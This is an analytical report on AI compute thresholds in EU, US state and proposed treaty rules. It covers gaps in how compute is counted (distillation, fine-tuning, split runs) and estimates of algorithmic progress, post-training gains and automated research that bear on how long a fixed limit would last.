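The exclusion of research most resembles the gap in the test ban. A developer can run any number of experiments to find a more efficient way to train, and none of that compute counts towards the model that benefits. Research is excluded for a practical reason, as there is no obvious rule for dividing its compute among models. The results of one experiment may help dozens of later models, and researchers also learn from failures. But under this exclusion, a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP on research and 9 × 10^24 on the final run stays below the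 threshold.

The American states use a shorter definition. The Illinois General Assembly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer makes. The definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation. It also sets no minimum size for a modification, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another's 10^26 model could arguably become a frontier developer.

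Under the EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the test becomes a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class. That is as much as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, and the Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third mark. It tied the test to the original model's compute because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

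The one-third rule also leaves a gap. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company uses another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it. The total is now 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The second company has used only 28 per cent of the original amount, so it has no duties as a developer, and the first company had no part in the change. Unless the Commission designates the model as risky for other reasons, apparently neither company has to treat it as risky.

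Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to gain capability without passing a threshold. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, which address some of these methods and leave others unresolved.

It was mainly the American executive order that left unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards the compute threshold. Researchers proposed counting it once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original compute, roughly the point at which they found a reliable gain in performance. The EU and Illinois rules go further and count all of a developer's own fine-tuning.

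Model expansion means adding new parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it, which saves an estimated 20 to 76 per cent of the compute needed to train from scratch. The EU rules now count the compute used to train the original model, but they don't adjust for the compute that expansion saves. At the upper estimate, a developer could use about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to produce the equivalent of a model trained from scratch with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and stay just under the 10^25 threshold.

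Distillation leaves the widest gap in the counting rules. Suppose a developer trains a strong model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then spends 4 × 10^24 on a second model that learns from its outputs, including the compute to generate them. Each model stays below the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission has now confirmed that the first model's training does not count towards the second. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such reuse can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. They want regulators to account for this, which could raise the second model's figure to 4 × 10^25.

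A tenfold correction would close the gap, but ten is the top of Pistillo and Villalobos's range, and they acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings. Regulators who applied the factor to every distilled model would treat many small, weak models as frontier models. Pistillo and Villalobos would also take account of inference, which no rule in force counts towards the training total.

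A treaty's wording can also create gaps. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the treaty. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these are freely available, so nobody can stop people from using them. But the articles that set the limits apply to each "training run" and don't specify whether compute from successive runs on one model is added together. A developer might propose ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP in place of one prohibited run. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but a clear rule on adding up runs would be safer than relying on the inspectors' judgement.

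### Is compute a good enough measure?

Compute is countable, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, whereas they can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The European Commission also favors compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number that even a small company can estimate. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present.

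Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She also objected, in a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, that many methods greatly improve a model but "don't contribute to training FLOP". A fixed threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models and catch harmless ones. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

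The legal scholar Sandra Wachter added that a threshold gives companies a reason to optimise a model to fit below it without making the model less dangerous.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the main defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk, and argue that regulators should use it only to decide which models to examine more closely, then base the developer's obligations on that examination. The EU rules partly follow this approach. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof and cannot use its own safety measures to escape the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

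The filter can make mistakes in both directions. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech or to read text aloud. They meet its test for general-purpose models, which requires more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. But the Commission does not count them as general-purpose, because they can do only one kind of task.

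Hooker's criticism is therefore weaker against a law that uses the threshold to trigger an examination than against a ban. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the developer loses some time and money. If a dangerous model falls below it, the regulator may still be able to act. A ban has no second stage to correct these mistakes, so it would prevent some useful models altogether and leave a dangerous model trained below the limit legal.

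Supporters of a ban reply that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on capabilities, but if a model is dangerous enough to justify a ban, finding out after training is too late. This is a good reason to limit compute instead, but it does not justify any particular threshold.

California found it hard to put a better measure into law. An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This would have answered much of Hooker's objection, because a model trained with better methods and less compute would still have been covered. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and the final bill dropped the clause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, questioning whether a law should depend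 on cost and compute rather than actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that mainly requires disclosure and uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold.

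## Estimating how algorithmic progress weakens a fixed threshold

The performance clause that California dropped from SB 1047 would have required regulators in later years to convert current compute into 2024 compute, because better training methods reach the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers make this conversion with a quantity called effective compute. The faster it grows, the sooner a fixed threshold stops restraining developers.

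### Effective compute and how to measure it

Effective compute is the actual compute of a training run multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. Suppose that in 2026 a developer needs only a quarter of the operations that the same result took in 2024. A run of 10^24 FLOP in 2026 then has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024 terms. If efficiency grows by the same factor *g* every year, a run with *C* operations that takes place *t* years after the reference year has:

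effective compute = C × g^t

A legal limit fixes *C* and leaves *g^t* free to grow.

People usually call this growth in efficiency algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that part of the gain comes from better training data, so the name is a little misleading.

Researchers cannot observe efficiency directly, so they infer it in two ways. The first is to collect models released over several years, choose a test score, and measure how far the compute needed to reach it has fallen. This trend covers every improvement at once but does not show where the gain came from. The second is ablation, in which they remove one improvement from a modern training recipe, train the model again, and measure how much more compute the weaker recipe needs. Ablation shows how much a particular improvement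 contributed, but only for the improvements they test, and only at a size of run they had the resources to do.

### Estimates from trends

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known figure, about 3× a year. It uses test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They are undemanding by current standards, but researchers had used them for many years, so the scores of old and new models could be compared.

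They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error *L* to its number of parameters *P* and its number of training tokens *D*:

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

*E* is the error that would remain however large the run, and the other letters are constants. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues multiplied *P* and *D* by factors that grow with the release date, then fitted the growth rates to the scores. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is 1.5 halvings a year, which reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, which people round to 3×. The interval corresponds to 1.8× to 5.3× a year. Epoch AI reports a later calculation with updated data that gave the same central figure but a wider interval, from 1.5× to 64×.

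This estimate is out of date. Its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so it leaves out the post-training methods behind much of the progress since. It also assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the equation cannot separate the effects of the two. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's essay, whose author worked on the 2024 study, calls this objection potentially devastating.

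*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate of about 6× a year. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind collaborated on the work, and Google DeepMind paid for it. A benchmark, or standard test, often becomes too easy within a year or two, so no single one covers a long period. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability.

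Separating the effect of compute from that of better methods requires knowing how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute and changes nothing else. Only three model families had enough data to estimate this, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1. Among the leading models, the part of capability that compute could not explain rose by 0.297 units a year. To match a year's rise without better methods, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, times as much compute.

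The result is sensitive to the uncertain number, 0.168, because it is in the denominator of an exponent. The figure from the Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, and the figure from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The paper treats the Llama 3.1 result with suspicion but finds no strong reason to exclude it. The full range runs from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×. Following the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable ones, gives about 9×.

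From the same calculation, Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 2.65. Under a fixed limit on compute, a gain of that size would take about three and a half years at the central rate, and between two and ten years across the range.

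OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020, but the newer model does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× a year. The essay's author guesses that the current rate, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2× and 50×, though he says his guess could change from day to day.

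Several studies have arrived at a figure of about 3× a year. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that their agreement is a coincidence, since one of the figures concerns the cost of running a model, not of training it.

### Catching up with a level already reached

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released between 2023 and 2025. It uses a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, it identifies the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line through them.

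The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, using weights the author chose by judgement, gave 57×, which the title rounds to 60×. The author's overall forecast for the following year was about 20×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

MIRI wants an international halt to the development of more capable AI, and a high figure helps its case, but the author listed the weaknesses in the data, which are public. The rates for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The highest rate came from models released within seven months of each other, and without that score the weighted average would be about 25×. The median of 16× is a better summary than the weighted average. The rate was also about 16× at the lowest score in the analysis, where the data cover almost two and a half years.

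In the comments on the full post, one critic objected that the fastest lines began with models such as Grok 3, whose developer had made up for inefficient methods with a huge amount of compute. When the author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another suspect model, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×. The critic then withdrew part of the objection. DeepSeek had reached a score of about 66 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and he expected some developer to need only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a score of 65 a year later. That is a fall of almost 13×, so the two disagreed less than they had thought.

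MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures how quickly other developers can match a capability once somebody has reached it, which the author calls catch-up. The 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper are closer to measuring the benefit of better methods to developers who are going beyond all earlier models.

Catching up is easier because developers already know the goal is possible, can train on the existing model's outputs, and may be able to use methods its developer has published. DistilBERT, a small language model and an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger model it learned from and took 3 per cent of the compute to train, according to Epoch AI. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if one ignores the compute used to train the larger model.

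Two other effects inflate the catch-up figure. Newer models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the tests. Many also use much more compute on each answer, which offsets part of the compute saved in training.

The right measure for a limit depends on which models exist when it takes effect. Catch-up is the right measure if governments want to stop a capability from spreading beyond the companies that already have it, but not if no model has the capability yet, because developers would have no existing model to learn from. Developers under a new treaty would first catch up with the strongest models from before the treaty, and would then need new methods of their own.

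### How long a limit of 10^24 FLOP would last

Suppose governments ban training above 10^24 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, and the best models at the time were trained with 10^26. A developer who stays within the limit must become 100 times more efficient to match them. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, this takes log(100) ÷ log(*g*) years, or 4.2 years when *g* is 3.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain | Years to a hundredfold gain | Years across the estimate's range |
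|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 4.2 | 2.8 to 7.8 |
| Combined benchmarks | 6× | 2.6 | 1.2 to never |
| Epoch AI author's guess | 10× | 2.0 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| Catch-up, median | 16× | 1.7 | Not given |
| Catch-up, MIRI author's expectation | 20× | 1.5 | 0.9 to 6.6 |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60× | 1.1 | Not given |

In this example, the developer is catching up to models that already exist, so the shorter times are more relevant if it is allowed to train on those models' outputs. If the treaty prevented that, the rates of 3× and 6× would be better guides.

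The example also uses a fixed point of comparison, the model trained with 10^26 FLOP. In the EU or California, where no law stops larger runs, the leading developers would have moved on to larger runs by the time a smaller developer matched that model. The thresholds in those jurisdictions would still cover the leaders, but they would miss models as capable as those that worried legislators when they set the thresholds.

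Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, governments would have to cut a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years to keep the same level of capability out of reach. At 6× a year, they would have to cut it to 4.6 × 10^21. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared, could reach that limit in about three days.

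In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes how efficiency gains would eventually let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. In the limiting case, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough, and limits on compute would no longer work. His range for efficiency gains is 3× to 60× a year. Training that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^22 FLOP, a week on 16 H100s, after 8.4 years at the slowest rate or 2.3 years at the fastest.

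These times all assume that efficiency would keep improving at its past rate after the limit took effect. But developers achieved that rate while their training runs were growing enormously, and a limit would end that growth.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used ablation to find out which improvements produced that gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they trained small models with and without some of the best-known improvements, and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

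Most of the tested changes were refinements to the Transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. They included different ways to tell the model the position of each word and to keep the numbers inside it within a stable range. Most saved less than half of the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes, including the move to the Transformer itself, gives 21.7×, but the measured gain from all of them together was 7.9×.

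The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with the size of the training run. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target for prediction error, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the two models' error curves and estimated a gain of about 77× at the compute levels of 2017, and 352× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical figure for notable models in 2023.

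A gain of this kind is called scale-dependent. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a hypothetical method that halves the compute needed at 10^15 FLOP but cuts it by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other large scale-dependent gain, in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a bigger model. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. By 2023, this correction gave an efficiency gain of about 3.7×.

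These two changes and smaller improvements account for a total gain of about 3,360× over the period, or 2.1× a year. The two changes make up 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be added.

These findings bear on how long a limit would last. If companies obtained much of the historical gain by applying the same few methods in larger and larger runs, that part of the trend would stop when the runs stopped growing. A developer at 10^24 FLOP already uses the Transformer and divides compute as the 2022 study advised, so it cannot gain from adopting them again. Gundlach and colleagues likewise write that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

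They also show that the measured rate depends on the model chosen for comparison. The efficiency of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek-V3 does, grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs of the same performance. These models are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every size, so the growth measured against ordinary Transformers is zero. A regulator who converts compute using a rate measured against an old design could conclude that small runs were becoming more dangerous when their developers had made no progress.

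The study has serious limits. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure depends on extrapolating across about five powers of ten, which Epoch AI calls heroic. The researchers acknowledge that a more careful search for good LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× they set out to explain, and they did not study improvements made after 2023. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in the last year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods alone cannot explain. Epoch AI's writer thinks better data is the more likely reason.

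For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested the role of data. They took one publicly documented training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12× gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave 3.7×. Newer collections are larger and much more carefully filtered, in one case by a program trained to predict which texts will improve a model.

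Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57× a year. At that rate, the hundredfold gain in the worked example would take about ten years. The figure is probably too low for large models, since the runs were small and the experiment left out synthetic data and post-training. On the other hand, the paper suggests that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poorer text, and notes that gains from filtering the same internet can't continue indefinitely.

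Better data weakens a limit differently from the Transformer, because a company can filter text without a large training run. The gains in this experiment appeared at a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 limit.

### What researchers could discover with small runs

A limit on large runs would slow progress further if researchers needed those runs to discover new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked for evidence in two models whose developers had published a lot of detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in them or their predecessors. For each one, he found the original paper and estimated the total compute of its experiments and the power of the chips they ran on.

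About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under either of two strict caps. One cap limited researchers to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, around 10^21 FLOP, and the other to hardware equivalent to eight H100 chips. Nine innovations took almost no compute because they were faster ways to carry out the same mathematics, so showing that they worked did not require a full training run. Some of these still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many machines, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

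Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be a thousand times looser than the one he tested, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes clusters of eight H100s as "small enough to be effectively undetectable". Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, which favours restricting research as well as compute.

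Barnett's count could understate or overstate the compute that algorithmic innovations need. He included only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and the larger runs that companies later used to check whether an idea still worked. He also left out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But researchers under a cap would probably run smaller tests and stop bad ones sooner, so some innovations that used more compute than the cap allows might have been possible with less.

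Barnett also counted every innovation equally, regardless of how much it contributed. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a few innovations produced most of the gain and many others produced little, so half of the innovations could account for almost all of the progress or hardly any. Barnett suggests that future work consider both the compute used to develop each innovation and its benefit.

The Transformer, the most valuable improvement on his list, took very little compute to discover. All the experiments in the original paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight long-outdated chips. The Transformer's advantage was already large at that scale, though most of its value came later, in much bigger runs. An improvement that depends on scale can therefore still be discovered with little compute.

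The division of compute between model and data shows the opposite. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 recommendation partly to the small models used in the experiments behind it. If a limit had held developers to that scale, they might have kept following the wrong advice. The mistake would also have mattered less to them, because it did little harm in small runs.

Small tests can also mislead in other ways. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An idea can also look bad at small scale and work at large scale. Training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, so researchers confined to models of that size might have abandoned one of the most important recent methods. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, though, they could still work with models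 far larger than GPT-2 and close in scale to DeepSeek-V3.

Research is also using more compute. Barnett found that, among innovations that used a significant amount, total compute rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation will use around 10^24 FLOP by 2028, on about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might then slow progress. Part of the rise may only reflect researchers using whatever chips they have.

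### How much compute goes into experiments

Companies seldom disclose how they divide their compute between experiments and training the models they release, and the figures they publish usually concern the final run. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, while Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but the comparison is good evidence that methods can make up for a shortage of chips. The reported hours cover only the final run, so they are poor evidence of how much compute DeepSeek needed to find those methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the most effective of these methods work best at scale.

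It is hard to predict how a limit on single training runs would affect research without knowing what share of compute goes into experiments. Such a limit does not restrict total compute. A company with 10^27 FLOP a year could still do a thousand runs of 10^24, or a million of 10^21, the level at which about half of Barnett's innovations were possible. If the company had been using most of its compute for a few giant runs, the limit would free that compute for experiments, and research on efficient training might speed up, but the limit would change much less if most of the compute already went into experiments.

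### Whether compute holds back automated research

AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own researchers, which could greatly weaken a fixed threshold. If AI systems do research, a company can add researchers by running more copies. Some people expect a feedback loop in which AI systems find better methods, and those methods produce more capable or more numerous systems that find further improvements faster. They call this a software intelligence explosion because it would need no additional chips. A limit on training compute would not directly stop it.

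Economists and AI researchers describe the strength of the loop with a number, *r*. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. If *r* is 1, doubling the effort doubles efficiency, so twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. Progress then continues at a steady exponential pace. If *r* is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before, and if it is below 1, the gains shrink and the loop fades. According to Epoch AI's essay, published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

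The dispute of 2025 and 2026 is about whether these estimates are informative. Several are based on the assumption that efficiency improves by 3× a year. If the true figure is nearer 10×, the same research effort has achieved more than people thought, so *r* should be higher and an explosion more likely. But the estimates are also calculated as if all the gains came from researchers' work. If a large part came from using a few methods in bigger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then *r* should be lower, because extra researchers could not reproduce those gains without extra compute.

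Epoch AI's author leans towards the second view. He argues that if improvements that work well at a fixed amount of compute were easy to find, people would probably have found them already. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year at about 15 per cent. Such a gain would cut the compute for a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today to 10^21.

The case against a compute bottleneck rests largely on improvements in training data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told the team behind the 2026 data experiment that many past improvements look like something automated researchers could find by trial and error, training small models on different collections of data. If so, data was not only the faster of the two sources of progress in the experiment but is also the easier to automate.

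Others have asked whether a shortage of data would itself stop the loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considered several objections, including that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concluded that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

Neither side has tested its position directly. The scaling experiments involve models far smaller than those in use, and nobody has yet measured what a laboratory of automated researchers achieves with fixed compute. Scher writes that the extent to which compute limits frontier research "is not publicly established", and notes that earlier work on automation reached different conclusions.

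A limit of 10^24 FLOP per run would cap the size of the models on which an automated laboratory could test its ideas, but the number of small experiments it could run would depend only on how many chips it had. If the important discoveries come from many small experiments, automated research could bring the hundredfold gain well before the 4.2 years implied by the historical rate. If they depend on large runs, the limit would delay that gain.

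## Measuring what is gained after pre-training

Some estimates of algorithmic progress leave out the gains developers make after pre-training, and others include those gains without separating them. This later work often uses a tiny fraction of the original compute, so a limit on large runs does little to prevent it. Anyone who sets a limit therefore needs to know how much a developer can improve an existing model.

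### Converting gains into training compute

It is hard to compare a method that raises a maths score with one that teaches a model to use a web browser. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with *C* operations and then improves it. Researchers measure the improved model's score and estimate *C′*, the compute a developer would have needed to reach that score without the improvement. Then:

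compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is just under the EU threshold of 10^25. An improvement worth 5× the pre-training compute would make it perform like a model pre-trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, four and a half times the threshold. If the improvement took 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, the developer would have used only 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP in all. A gain of 1.12× would be enough to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

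Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took results from other papers and looked for cases in which a small, improved model beat a much larger one without the improvement. The ratio between the two models' training compute then gives a minimum for the gain. Some of their results:

| Method | What the developer does | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Inference compute per answer |
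|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Trains the model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20× on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Minerva | Trains it on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5× on easier tests, over 67× on harder maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT | Trains it on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |
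| Orca | Trains a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10× | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Verifier | Has the model write 100 answers and a second model pick the best | Over 26× on maths problems | 0.05% | 200× |
| Chain of thought | Asks the model to reason step by step | Over 9× on many tests | None | 10× |

Most of the methods studied had a gain above 5×, and their one-time cost was usually below 1 per cent of the cost of pre-training. A gain of 5× on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as five times the training compute would. For example, InstructGPT became much better at following instructions but no better at many other things.

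The extrapolated figures are much less reliable than the direct comparisons. Assuming that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the researchers estimated Minerva's gain on one maths test at 1,700×, or 1.2 million× if the model also answered repeatedly and submitted its most common answer. They called some of these estimates implausibly high. Their sources were mostly papers that introduced a successful method, so the sample probably leans towards large gains. The models are also old, and the evidence since 2024 is stronger for reinforcement learning and inference than for the other methods.

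### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little compute because it uses little data. To train the verifier in the table, researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens a solution. That makes 150 million tokens, or 0.05 per cent of the 300 billion used to pre-train the model.

Minerva took more compute. Its developers started with PaLM, a large language model, and trained it further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, keeping many of the symbols essential to a formula's meaning that ordinary cleaning removes. Fine-tuning helped most on the two hardest tests, where ordinary training data had taught the model least. On those, a version with 8 billion parameters beat the original PaLM with 540 billion. On the two easier tests, a version with 62 billion parameters did slightly worse than the original, so the gain there was below 9×.

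The effect on general ability is much smaller. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning with 14.4 per cent of the original compute raises a language model's general performance by about 2 per cent. They cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. This fits the large gains Davidson and colleagues found, since a model may learn a skill in pre-training but seldom use it until it is trained to.

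More recent work supports the view that fine-tuning can't replace pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance that developers have reached after post-training at each level of pre-training compute. The gain from post-training depended on the task, but the best performance rose consistently with pre-training compute. A limit on pre-training would therefore still lower the best performance developers could reach by fine-tuning, though that performance would be higher than the untuned model suggests.

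### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly 10× as much pre-training to match o1 on three tests, one of advanced science questions and two of competition maths. Such tests suit reasoning models particularly well. The figure also combines the gains from o1's extra training and from its use of more compute on each answer.

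DeepSeek's models offer a cleaner comparison, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 6 per cent more than V3. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.9. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which did not have this kind of training, scores 137.7 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred times R1's compute. DeepSeek's efficient pre-training partly explains how R1 outscores GPT-4.5 with so much less compute, but it cannot explain why R1 outscores V3.

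Epoch AI found that the leading score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Other things also improved in the same period, including the supply of chips, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

These gains took little compute at first, but the amount has grown quickly. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the compute used for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months. If a developer uses 100 units for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total only from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that growth at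 this rate could not last much more than a year.

As reinforcement learning takes up more compute, it becomes harder to stay under a threshold that counts it. The developer in the earlier example has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training. If reinforcement learning uses 10 per cent as much, the total is 9.9 × 10^24, which is still under the EU threshold. If it uses a third as much, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is over.

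Much of the compute goes into generating attempts, and most of the rest goes into scoring them and updating the weights. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), checking only the final answer takes little compute but gives the model little guidance, while using a second model to score each step gives more guidance and takes more compute.

Reinforcement learning also has limits that more compute doesn't easily remove. If a model never solves a problem, there is no success to reinforce. *CoScale-RL* (2026) addressed this by fine-tuning the model on worked solutions to the problems it couldn't yet solve, then moving each problem to reinforcement learning once the model began to get it right. The method works, but it needs a source of worked solutions.

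*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, in mathematical reasoning, bigger models learn more from each unit of compute, though this advantage shrinks as models grow. On the same compute budget, a model with 32 billion parameters initially did better than one with 72 billion, probably because the smaller model could take more training steps.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested many ways of dividing compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, using chess models with 20 million to 680 million parameters. When a model had one attempt at each chess puzzle, reinforcement learning always helped, and the best share of compute to spend on it rose with total compute. When a model had 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped less, and extra pre-training was often the better use of compute. Part of the benefit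 of reinforcement learning therefore seems to be that the model finds on its first attempt an answer it could already have found in several. Chess models this small are weak evidence about large language models, but the same effect there would explain why the gains look so large on tests that allow only one answer.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

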